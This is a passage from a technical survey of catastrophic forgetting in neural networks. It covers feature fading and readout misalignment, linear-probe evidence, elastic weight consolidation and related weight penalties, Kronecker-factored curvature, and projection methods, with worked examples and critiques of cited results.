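If two features of length one are at 60 degrees to each other, their dot product is 0.5, so each has a capacity of $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$. The table shows what happens when the first feature also shrinks.

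| Situation | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Perpendicular, first at half length | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| At 60° | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| At 60°, first at half length | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.94 |

Training on a new task can rotate a feature vector or change its length. When a vector rotates towards another, the two overlap more and both features lose capacity. When a vector shortens, which is called fading, its feature loses capacity only if it overlaps with others. A feature can also lose capacity when the vector of an overlapping feature lengthens. Readout misalignment occurs when the feature vectors change but the later weights that read them do not.

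### What later layers can repair

Later layers can repair a feature's misalignment by adjusting the weights that read the feature. Masip and colleagues argue that later layers cannot recover lost capacity, because a perfect linear readout requires a feature to be perpendicular to all the others.

That is too strict as a general rule. For the two features at 60 degrees, the readout vector $(1, -0.58)$ recovers the first feature exactly, since its dot product is 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second. A later layer can also multiply a faded feature back up. But both corrections amplify any noise in the activations, and they stop working in heavy superposition. Once the other features span the whole space, no readout vector can be perpendicular to all of them, so a linear readout of one feature also picks up some of the others.

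### The feature-reader model

To work out when features come to harm, Masip and colleagues analyse a small model whose features are known in advance. A readout vector $w$ turns the activations into a prediction, $\hat{y}(x) = w^{\top}a(x)$, and training adjusts both $w$ and the feature vectors. During training on a new task, the expected change in feature $i$ after one step is

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j S_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w.$$

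The alignment $\gamma_j = w^{\top}\phi_j$ measures how strongly the readout relies on feature $j$. The co-activation $S_{ij}$ is the average of $f_i f_j$ over the new task's inputs. The contribution $\beta_i$ is the average of the target times $f_i$, and it measures how well feature $i$ predicts the target.

The bracket is the average of the error times the feature's activation, the same product that determines the update to a single linear layer. The feature vector moves towards $w$ if the output tends to be too low when the feature is present, and away from $w$ if the output tends to be too high. The readout moves along a weighted sum of the active feature vectors.

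The old task is forgotten least when the new task uses entirely different features. If the new inputs never activate feature $i$, then $S_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are zero and $\phi_i$ does not change. Weight decay removes this protection because it shrinks all weights slightly at every step, including those for features the new data never activate.

The worst case in the analysis is a shared feature with conflicting roles, such as one that counted towards a positive answer in the old task but counts against it in the new one. The errors are then large and the feature vector moves a long way. Features that are active in the new task but irrelevant to it are also at risk. Training moves them so that they don't disturb the output, and nothing in the new loss rewards keeping them distinct.

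Masip and colleagues tested this with 80 features in a 20-dimensional layer, five synthetic regression tasks and five readouts per task. Forgetting was much worse when every task activated all the features but used only some of them than when each task had its own features. The old features overlapped more, grew weaker, and no longer matched their readouts.

More readouts made the damage worse. A feature that is irrelevant to the new task does not affect the new output if it is perpendicular to every readout vector. In a 20-dimensional layer, one readout leaves 19 dimensions for such features, while five can leave as few as 15, and the old features crowd together in them.

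Depth also increased forgetting. In a single-layer encoder, each feature has its own column of weights, but in a deeper one, features share the later weight matrices, so an update to an active feature also moves the inactive ones. Deeper encoders destroyed almost all of the old features' capacity when tasks shared features. They lost little capacity when tasks used separate features, but the network still forgot, apparently because the feature vectors grew longer and the old readouts then gave the wrong values. These deeper encoders had no nonlinear units, which isolates the effect of depth but makes them less like practical networks.

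### Why intermediate similarity often hurts most

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, began with two results that seemed to contradict each other. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the next task was also about objects than when it was about animals. But a network trained on two animal classes and two object classes, and then on two more object classes, forgot the original objects more than the animals.

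Their explanation is that similarity depends on the features a network has learned. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently, so an animal task still activates the same features. The four-class task forces the network to separate animals from objects, so the animal features then have little overlap with those used by a new object task.

Researchers varied task similarity gradually by blending images and labels from the first task into a dissimilar second one. Forgetting was worst for intermediate blends. This fits the interference formula for a linear layer, which gives little interference when tasks are very different, because they overlap little, or when they are identical, because there is little error to correct.

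Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same peak in a setting they could analyse exactly. They trained a "student" network to imitate two "teacher" networks in turn, with a separate output head for each. The student had two hidden units, enough for both teachers, which had one each. It forgot most when the teachers' input weights were moderately correlated. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can easily use a separate hidden unit for each teacher when the teachers' weights are perpendicular, but has trouble separating them when the weights are correlated.

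Experiments in wider networks varied the similarity of the features separately from the similarity of the readouts. The tasks that caused the least forgetting depended on when it was measured. Peak forgetting during training was lowest for tasks with perpendicular features and identical readouts, while forgetting at the end of training was lowest for identical tasks. Learning the same task again with a new readout head temporarily disturbs the features before they settle back.

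In the feature-reader model, forgetting was close to zero when tasks shared no features and rose as they shared more. When tasks shared all their features, the old tasks lost 33% of their original performance if the features had opposite roles in the new task, 36% if the roles were unrelated and 21% if they were identical. The peak at intermediate similarity is therefore small and appears only as the features' roles change. Similarity meant something different in each of the three studies, so "intermediate similarity" is a loose summary of what causes forgetting. It is more accurate to say that forgetting comes from reusing the same features for different purposes.

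With identical roles, the 21% loss came almost entirely from misalignment. The feature vectors had grown about 44% longer, so the old readouts overshot, but retrained readouts lost almost nothing. With opposite roles, retrained readouts still lost 16%, even though the features' length and capacity had both increased. Masip and colleagues attribute this loss to changes in the angles between features, which can make an old combination of features impossible to read.

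### A vision transformer on Split CIFAR-10

We do not know a trained network's features in advance, so Masip and colleagues estimated them with a crosscoder. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features from several networks' activations and gives each feature a separate vector in each network. They trained a small vision transformer on five two-class CIFAR-10 tasks in sequence, with a separate head for each task, and applied the crosscoder to copies saved after each task. For each task, they tracked the five features that mattered most to the classifier. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

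Overlap between these features stayed fairly stable while accuracy on old tasks fell. The feature vectors grew while the network was learning their task and shrank afterwards. Training used no weight decay, so updates for the new tasks must have caused the shrinking. Many features important to the first task responded to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass. These features remained active in later tasks but predicted different classes, which is close to the model's worst case.

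Masip and colleagues tested whether misalignment caused the forgetting by building a new classifier head for each old task. They made each head by adding up the current feature vectors, weighted by their original importance. If the features had only changed direction, this head should have restored the accuracy. It did for the first task, dogs against trucks, which shares features with the second, cats against cars. It helped only marginally on the other tasks, and they conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

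The test is too weak to establish that conclusion. The new head used five estimated features per task and was not trained on old images. Under the framework's formula, a feature that fades without overlapping others keeps its full capacity, and a trained head could amplify it. The experiment compared the new head with the original classifier and a random combination of feature vectors, so it does not show how much a retrained head would have recovered. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary.

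When the tasks shared a single head, overlap increased more and the features faded less sharply. With a shared head, every image from the new task also trains the network to give low scores to the old classes, which pushes any active features away from the old classes' readouts.

### What a retrained head can recover

A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on a network's frozen features. In continual learning, researchers usually train it on the old task's full training set. Its accuracy shows how well a linear classifier could still separate the old classes.

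Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks without protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8% with the original head, but a probe after the last task still reached 64.8%. In a network four times as wide, the original head reached 21.2% and the probe 70.5%. They concluded that the features often undergo little forgetting.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, showed that this conclusion needs a control. A probe can do well on a task the network has never seen, because other tasks teach useful general features. They therefore measured forgetting relative to what the network gained by learning the task:

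$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy just before it}}.$$

Suppose probe accuracy is 70% before the task, 83% just after it and 71% at the end. The drop is only 12 points, but that is 12 of the 13 points the network gained. On nineteen miniImageNet tasks, the features, like the output, lost nearly everything they had gained from each task except the first few.

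To explain those exceptions, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after the first task, the ordinary network's probe accuracy on that task was 23.4 points higher than that of a network that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the advantage had shrunk to 0.1 points. For each of the first nine tasks, the final advantage was at most 2.3 points.

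A linear probe could therefore recover hardly any information specific to the old task. Almost everything it could recover was also available from the other tasks, and the test does not show whether the network kept this shared information or relearned it later.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, reached a similar result with a different approach. Late in training, a network's features for the current classes concentrate in a small subspace spanned by the class averages. Soon after a switch to a new task, the average features of old classes had almost no component in that subspace, just like those of classes the network had not yet seen. Some information about old classes survives outside the subspace, but the paper's theory predicts that it shrinks exponentially under weight decay.

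Lanzillotta and colleagues found that replaying even a small buffer of old examples kept the old classes separable, but the network's own head recovered its full accuracy only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. Many decision boundaries fit a few stored examples, and most of them fit the rest of the class badly. The same gap appears in Davari and colleagues' results, where, with five stored images per class, final accuracy on the first task was 52.1% with the network's own head and 74.2% with a probe.

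### The Stable Recovery Manifold

Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, make a stronger claim for the survival of earlier representations. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes each and retrained a head for the first task after each one. The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from 77.0% to 9.4%, while the retrained heads averaged 69.6%. Trivedi and Melwani report that the recoverable knowledge occupies a stable subspace of about 8 dimensions within the final layer's 512, even though the main directions of the layer's activations rotated by an average of 65 degrees.

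The eight-dimension figure is little evidence of how the network stores old knowledge. Trivedi and Melwani counted how many directions a probe's weight matrix needed to keep 90% of the probe's accuracy. A linear classifier for ten classes has only ten rows of weights, so it can use at most ten directions. Adding the same vector to every row does not change the predicted class, so at most nine directions matter. The measured values were between seven and nine at every stage, as one would expect from almost any ten-class probe, even one on a network that had never been trained on the task.

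They also report that three measures explain 82% of the variation in recoverability, and that rotation of the subspace is the strongest single predictor, with a correlation of −0.86. These results come from ten checkpoints in one training sequence. One of the three measures is the accuracy of a linear probe, which is nearly the same as the accuracy of a retrained head. Rotation also increased steadily over time, so it would correlate negatively with anything that declined. In the combined model, its coefficient is slightly positive, even though the correlation is negative.

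Their earlier paper, *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), found much weaker correlations between drift and probe accuracy, of −0.24 and −0.34. These are hard to reconcile with the later claim that rotation governs recovery. The earlier paper also describes the surviving information as spread over many dimensions. This finding is compatible with a classifier that uses eight directions, because the paper measured how much of the final activations lay along the main directions of the original ones, not how many directions a probe needed.

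### Which layers forget

Most studies find the damage in the higher layers, nearer the output. Ramasesh and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on one half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then the other. Restoring the highest layers to their state after the first task recovered much of the lost accuracy, while restoring the lowest layers did not. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the networks learned it.

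They also compared activations before and after the second task using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation. The later layers changed most, but a low score does not mean that the information is gone. Davari and colleagues repeated the experiment with probes on a ResNet. In the last block, where the similarity score had been 0.22, probe accuracy fell by only 5.7 points. In the earlier blocks, it changed by less than 1.3 points in either direction.

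Early layers may even improve. In Trivedi and Melwani's earlier experiment, probes on the first two of four stages were slightly more accurate at the end than just after the first task, while the last stage kept 76% of its probe accuracy. Masip and colleagues likewise found that features important to old tasks gained capacity in the earlier layers of their transformer.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the early layers have kept what they learned from the old task. Features that detect edges and textures are useful for nearly all photographs, so later tasks keep training them. In the Trivedi and Melwani experiment, a probe on the first stage scored 66.9%, well above the 54.8% the whole network scored when it first learned the task. A probe that outperforms the original network is partly learning the task again from general features.

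### Do the results conflict?

The studies use "recovery" for different things.

| Study | What counts as recovery | Head retrained on old data? | Layers tested for recovery | Control network that skipped the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masip and colleagues, transformer | A head rebuilt from tracked features works again | No | Final | No |
| Davari and colleagues | A new head can separate the old classes | Yes | Final and earlier | No |
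| Hess and colleagues | A new head does better than it would if the network had skipped the task | Yes | Final | Yes |
| Trivedi and Melwani | A new head can separate the old classes | Yes | Final and earlier | No |

The transformer result and the high probe scores are compatible. A head rebuilt from a handful of tracked vectors may fail to read a faded feature that a head trained on thousands of labelled images can still read. The trained head can also use features the old classifier never relied on, including some the network learned from later tasks.

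Researchers disagree about what a high probe score means. Davari and colleagues and Trivedi and Melwani take it as evidence that old knowledge survives, but only Hess and colleagues tested how much of the score depended on having learned the task. Their evidence suggests that a network trained from scratch without protection against forgetting loses most of what was specific to an old task and keeps, or relearns, what other tasks share with it. The mismatch between the old output head and the changed representations then lowers accuracy on the old task further.

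Pretrained networks may behave differently. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that theirs lost almost no separability, even with very little replay. The networks may have retained features learned from earlier tasks, but broad pretraining could also have supplied most of the useful features before the first task began. Distinguishing these explanations would require Hess and colleagues' control, comparing a pretrained network that learns the task with one that skips it.

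## Penalising changes to important weights: the standard regularisers

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the new task's loss for moving weights away from their old values. The penalty is steeper for weights that mattered more to the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), who introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to anchoring each weight with a spring, with stiffer springs for the more important weights.

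### How EWC works

First, the network trains on old task $A$ as usual and ends at weights $\theta^*_A$. EWC then estimates how important each weight is from the diagonal of the Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

To measure a weight's importance, we take an old input, draw a label from the model's own predicted probabilities, and calculate how steeply the log-probability of that label changes with the weight. The importance is the square of this slope, averaged over many inputs and labels. For a linear unit that predicts "yes" with probability $p$, the value for a weight with input $a$ is $p(1-p)a^2$. With $p = 0.9$ and $a = 2$, this is 0.36. If the input is always zero, the importance is also zero, and the weight can change without penalty.

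The network then trains on new task $B$ with the loss

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. EWC needs no old data at this stage, only the old value and the importance of each weight.

The penalty is the second-order estimate of forgetting, $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$, with the diagonal of the Fisher information in place of the Hessian. The full Fisher matrix equals the Hessian near a minimum if the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, as Benzing (2020) notes in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*. The Fisher also takes less computation to estimate, because it needs only first derivatives.

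The formula also follows from Bayes' rule. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, then

$$\log p(\theta|A,B) = \log p(B|\theta) + \log p(\theta|A) - \log p(B).$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss, and the last does not depend on the weights. The probability of each weight setting given task $A$, $p(\theta|A)$, contains all the information the old data gives about the weights. If we could store that distribution exactly, we could delete the old data without losing any of that information.

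A neural network's posterior over its weights after task A is too complicated to store. EWC therefore uses the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*_A$ whose width is set by the curvature there. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, which gives the quadratic penalty. Aich (2021) works through each step in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*. The derivation gives the penalty a weight of $\lambda = 1$, so if the best value is far from 1, this suggests that the Gaussian is a poor fit.

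Both accounts assume that some weights near $\theta^*_A$ also solve the new task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues consider this likely because large networks have many solutions to each task.

### Early results and a warning

On permuted MNIST, networks with plain training forgot the first task, while an equal penalty on every weight left too little freedom to learn the second. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that networks trained with EWC could remember the first task and still learn the second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that networks trained with EWC forgot much less than those with plain training on permuted and rotated MNIST, but learned new tasks slightly less well.

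Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). Without EWC, the total score across all ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, the agents learned several games but did not match ten separately trained networks.

To find out why, they added noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise that mostly avoided the weights with high Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher estimate was informative. But noise confined to directions that the estimate marked as irrelevant, which should have done no harm, did as much as the noise that mostly avoided high-Fisher weights, so the estimate understated the importance of some weights.

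### Other measures of importance

Synaptic intelligence measures importance during training. At each step, it multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's movement, which gives that weight's share of the fall in the loss. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, add up these shares as $\omega_i$ and set

$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(\Delta_i)^2 + \xi},$$

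where $\Delta_i$ is the weight's total movement and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is then $c\,\Omega_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$, with strength $c$. If the loss along one weight is $2\theta^2$ and training moves the weight from 1 to 0, the loss falls by 2 over a distance of 1. Ignoring $\xi$, the importance is 2, and with $c = 1$ the penalty recreates the original loss exactly.

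*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) instead measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, by averaging the size of the gradient of the squared output over a set of inputs. This requires no labels, so the measure can keep adapting after deployment. A network in a fixed surveillance camera, for instance, could keep what it needs for that camera's viewing conditions and forget the rest. Aljundi and colleagues present the lack of labels as an advantage over EWC, but the Fisher information as defined above doesn't need true labels either, because the labels come from the model.

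The three measures are closely related. Benzing shows that synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher information. Synaptic intelligence does so by accident, because it estimates the gradient from the same small batch of examples that produced the weight update. The noise in that batch is therefore multiplied by itself and does not average out.

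Benzing tested this by separating the two parts. On Split CIFAR, standard synaptic intelligence scored 74.4%, a version without the bias 72.5%, and a version with only the bias 75.1%. EWC scored 73.1% and memory aware synapses 73.7%. Synaptic intelligence therefore doesn't work for the reason originally given, that it credits each weight with its share of the progress. The bias also makes the method sensitive to batch size. With batches of 2,048 examples, which contain less noise, its accuracy fell to 70.0%, while a version that measured the Fisher-like quantity directly stayed at 74.4%.

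### Penalising changed outputs

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) lets the weights change but penalises changes in the network's outputs. Before training, the method runs every new image through the old network and records the probabilities it gives for the old classes. It then trains the network on the new labels, with a second loss term that keeps the old-task outputs close to the recorded ones.

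Before comparing the probabilities, the method takes their square roots and rescales these to add up to one. This turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, giving more weight to the smaller value, which carries information about how similar the classes are.

This method uses the new images in place of the old ones. That works if both sets depend on the same features, but the old network's outputs on photographs of birds provide little information about how it classifies handwritten digits. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may sample the old domain poorly, though the network largely kept its accuracy on old tasks in their experiments.

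Learning without Forgetting later gained a reputation for failing on long sequences of tasks. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (Oren and Wolf, 2021) disputes this. With a suitable architecture and standard image augmentation, the method outperformed newer methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet in the task-incremental setting. The other methods gained less from the same changes.

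### What the diagonal leaves out

EWC and its two close relatives give each weight its own importance and ignore how weights work together. Suppose a linear model with squared loss has learned one old input, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The full curvature matrix and its diagonal are

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

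The table compares the true cost of a move of length one, $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, with the diagonal estimate, $\Delta^{\top}D\Delta$.

| Move | True cost | Diagonal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Along $(0.8, -0.6)$, perpendicular to the old input | 0 | 0.461 |
| Along $(0.6, 0.8)$, the old input itself | 1 | 0.539 |
| First weight only, $(1, 0)$ | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The diagonal approximation is exact when only one weight changes. When both change, it ignores the way their effects can cancel, so the penalty for the harmless change is nearly as large as the penalty for the most harmful one.

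This can give worse results than using no penalty. Suppose the new task has the single input $(0.8, -0.6)$ and its output must rise by 1. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the new input, which solves the new task and leaves the old answer unchanged. With the diagonal penalty at $\lambda = 1$, the best move is about $(0.67, -0.28)$, which raises the new output by only 0.70 and changes the old output by 0.17. The penalty restricts the second weight more than the first, which tilts the move towards the old input.

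### Kronecker-factored curvature

Storing more of the curvature matrix would help, but the full matrix is far too large to store. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its curvature matrix has 100 million entries.

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate each layer's curvature as a Kronecker product of two small matrices:

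$$H_l \approx Q_l \otimes \mathcal{H}_l.$$

$Q_l$ is the average of $aa^{\top}$ over the layer's inputs $a$, and records which inputs tend to be active together. $\mathcal{H}_l$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before the nonlinearity. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other, so two 100-by-100 matrices, with 20,000 entries in total, can approximate the matrix of 100 million entries. In the two-weight example, this form recovers $F$ exactly. In general, it still ignores interactions between layers and treats the two factors as independent.

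The original EWC experiments added a new penalty for each task, which may count early tasks too heavily. Online EWC keeps a single penalty centred on the weights learned after the most recent task and adds each task's curvature to a running total.

On 50 permuted MNIST tasks, using a network with only two hidden layers of 100 units, the Kronecker version kept average accuracy above 90%, close to the accuracy of joint training. The diagonal version did worse on both the first task and the latest one at every penalty strength shown.

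The second test used a sequence of five image datasets, with a separate head for each.

| Final accuracy (%) | MNIST | notMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence | 87.27 | 79.12 | 84.61 | 77.44 | 57.61 | 77.21 |
| EWC (diagonal) | 97.83 | 94.73 | 89.13 | 79.80 | 53.29 | 82.96 |
| EWC with Kronecker factors | 97.85 | 94.92 | 89.31 | 85.75 | 58.78 | 85.32 |
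| Online Kronecker version | 97.17 | 94.78 | 90.36 | 85.59 | 59.11 | 85.40 |

Using a better curvature estimate in EWC barely improved results on the first three datasets but added about six points on each of the last two. The diagonal version already retained the early tasks well but learned the later ones poorly, as one would expect if its penalty also discouraged harmless weight changes. Replacing the separate penalties with a single one barely changed the average.

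On permuted MNIST, Ritter and colleagues also recalculated every old task's curvature at the current weights, using the old data, but this did not significantly change the results. This is some evidence that outdated curvature is not a serious problem, though a strong penalty keeps the weights close to where the stored curvature is still accurate. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) later applied Laplace penalties to pretrained models in which only a small number of weights are trained.

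### Can a weight penalty separate classes it never sees together?

Better curvature estimates may not be enough to prevent forgetting in the class-incremental setting. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, argue that weight penalties cannot teach a network to distinguish old classes from new ones.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an input and $A_i$ the output weights for class $i$, so that the score for the class is $\phi(x)^{\top}A_i$. To classify an old image $x$ of class $i$ correctly, the network must satisfy

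$$\phi(x)^{\top}A_i > \phi(x)^{\top}A_j$$

for every new class $j$. During the old task, $A_j$ does not exist yet. During the new task, $x$ is no longer available. Training can therefore never check this inequality, and protecting the old weights only preserves the comparisons among old classes.

They illustrate this with four points in two tasks. The first task's output weights stay frozen while the second task learns its own.

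| Point | True class | Score for 0: $(-1,0)$ | Score for 1: $(1,0)$ | Score for 2: $(1,2)$ | Score for 3: $(-1,3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1,1)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $(0,-2)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| $(-3,-2)$ | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

Lesort and colleagues point to the first row, where an old point now gets its highest score from class 3. But the example proves less than it seems to, because both new points are also misclassified. The new weights separate class 2 from class 3, but an old class scores higher on each new point. Ordinary training with a shared head compares all four scores, so it would not settle on these weights. The weights $(1,-3)$ and $(-2,-2)$ classify all four points correctly with the old weights still frozen. A solution can therefore exist when the old weights are fully protected, but the penalty does not steer training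 towards it.

Whether the output weights for new classes exist during the old task depends on how one builds the head. If all the outputs are there from the start, the first task teaches the network to give the unused classes low scores on old images, and a penalty may help preserve those low scores. Ritter and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a ten-way classifier that learned digits 0–4 and then 5–9. S.-W. Lee and colleagues had reported in 2017 that EWC scored just over 50% on this test, about what a network would score if it knew only half the digits. Ritter and colleagues did significantly better with both kinds of curvature once they made the penalty much stronger.

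The Fisher formula suggests why the penalty had to be so strong. The importance of a weight leading to an unused class is $p(1-p)a^2$, and $p$ is close to zero because the network has learned never to predict that class. EWC therefore gives the least protection to the weights that are about to change most.

Richer penalties can contain some information about old inputs, so another premise, that penalties contain none, is not strictly true. If the features stay fixed, the average squared score that new class $j$ gets on old images is $A_j^{\top}QA_j$, where $Q$ is the input matrix from the Kronecker method. One could keep that score small without storing any images. Standard penalties don't do this for newly added classes, because the output weights for those classes have no old values to be kept near.

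Lesort and colleagues also argue that a network can learn features that distinguish two classes only if it sees both. But it may get such features from other tasks or from pretraining. Even then, the problem in the output layer alone can make weight penalties fail, as a later experiment with a frozen pretrained network, described below, shows.

Lesort and colleagues trained on three ten-class datasets in sequence: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). With a separate head for each dataset, EWC, its Kronecker version and a gradient projection method all clearly beat fine-tuning. With one head for all 30 classes, they did little better than fine-tuning. Replay of 100 stored images per class worked well in both settings. Lesort and colleagues tuned the penalty strengths with separate heads and reused them for the shared head, where Ritter and colleagues had needed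 much stronger penalties, so the comparison probably understates how well the penalties can work.

Their argument shows that a weight penalty does not guarantee separation between old and new classes. They also claim that training cannot correct the inequality if it starts out false. This is too strong, because training on new data constantly changes the scores on old inputs and can correct them by chance.

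### Is the problem how the penalty enters?

de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, blame the way a penalty combines with the new task's gradient. With a shared head, the gradient for a new example $x$ has two parts:

$$\nabla L(x) = G_{\text{new}}(x) + G_{\text{old}}(x).$$

The first part helps the network learn the new class, and the second pushes down the scores of old classes. The second part differs from one example to the next, but the penalty's gradient depends only on the current weights. The penalty can therefore cancel the average push but not the push from each example, however accurate its curvature estimate is.

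Their alternative, Equilibrium Fisher Control (EFC), applies the protection inside the network's activity before the weights change. For each neuron $k$ it calculates a preservation signal

$$\gamma_k = \beta\,a_k^{\top}D_k(\theta_k - \theta_k^*),$$

where $a_k$ is the activity coming into the neuron, $D_k$ is the diagonal Fisher information for its incoming weights, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The signal is large only when the current example uses weights that were important before and have since moved.

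A second signal, $\psi$, pushes the activity towards the right answer for the new task. Together, the two signals multiply each neuron's normal activity by $e^{\psi+\gamma}$. The network runs until its activity settles, using the smallest $\psi$ that minimises the loss. The weights then change so that the network will need a smaller $\psi$ next time. Changes that conflict with old knowledge require a larger $\psi$, so learning favours other changes. According to the paper's theory, which assumes small steps near the old solution, the resulting updates approximate the gradient divided by the full curvature of the old task, even though EFC stores only the diagonal.

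To test whether a poor estimate of the curvature was to blame, de Haan and colleagues trained a network on two Split MNIST tasks, keeping it small enough to calculate the full Fisher matrix. The similarity between the diagonal approximation and the full matrix was only about 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet a penalty using the full matrix still failed in the class-incremental setting. The loss over all classes fell at first and then rose, while with EFC it kept falling.

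The main comparison used five random seeds and measured class-incremental accuracy. For the two colour-image benchmarks, only the layers on top of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18 were trained.

| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.3% | 19.6% | 3.8% |
| EWC | 19.8% | 20.9% | 4.6% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 19.7% | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| EFC | 51.4% | 50.2% | 8.8% |
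| Replay (DER++, 200 stored examples) | 71.1% | 62.3% | 10.5% |
| Joint training | 98.2% | 92.2% | 60.0% |

On CIFAR-10, joint training reached 92.2% and EWC only 20.9% with the same frozen features, so missing features cannot explain EWC's failure. EFC more than doubled EWC's score on the first two benchmarks without storing any images. It still trailed replay by 20 and 12 points, and its standard deviations across seeds were large, at 4.8 and 7.0 points. The gap on Tiny-ImageNet was only 1.7 points, but replay could store just one image per class on average because that benchmark has 200 classes. In the task-incremental setting, where old and new classes don't compete, EFC scored within two points of the best weight penalty on every benchmark.

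These results are good evidence that a better curvature estimate alone does not make a weight penalty work in the class-incremental setting. The proposed cause is less certain, for two reasons. When training takes small steps, differences between examples largely average out, so a penalty that cancelled the average push on the weights should prevent most of the damage. EFC also changes how the network computes its activity and learns from errors, and the experiments don't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of how the protection is applied.

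EFC also requires a lot of computation because the network has to settle into equilibrium at every learning step. De Haan and colleagues write that it does not scale well to larger networks and is sensitive to its extra settings. EFC's stored diagonal also becomes outdated, as EWC's does.

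## Projecting updates away from directions that old tasks use

A weight penalty discourages changes to the weights an old task relies on, but a strong enough gradient from the new task can still change them. Projection methods remove the harmful part of each update, which lies in directions the old tasks use, and leave the rest at full strength. Ideally, the weights then don't change at all in those directions.

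### The two-weight example with projection

In the earlier example, the old task has the single input $(1, 0)$ with target 1, and training has brought the weights to $(1, 0)$. The new input is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with target 0. The old task uses only the direction $(1, 0)$, so projection deletes the first component of every update. Only the second weight can move, and the new task requires

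$$\cos\theta + w_2\sin\theta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_2 = -\cot\theta.$$

The weights $(1, -\cot\theta)$ answer both tasks correctly, but reaching them takes a longer step.

| Angle between inputs | Plain training: length of step | Plain training: error on old input | Projection: length of step | Projection: error on old input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0 |
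| 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.97 | 5.67 | 0 |
| 0° | 1 | 1 | no solution | – |

Small angles also slow training. With learning rate $\eta$, a plain step multiplies the error on the new input by $1 - \eta$, while a projected step multiplies it by $1 - \eta\sin^2\theta$. At 10 degrees and a learning rate of 0.1, plain training halves the error in seven steps, while projected training needs about 230. At 0 degrees, projection removes the whole update, so the model learns nothing.

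### Orthogonal gradient descent

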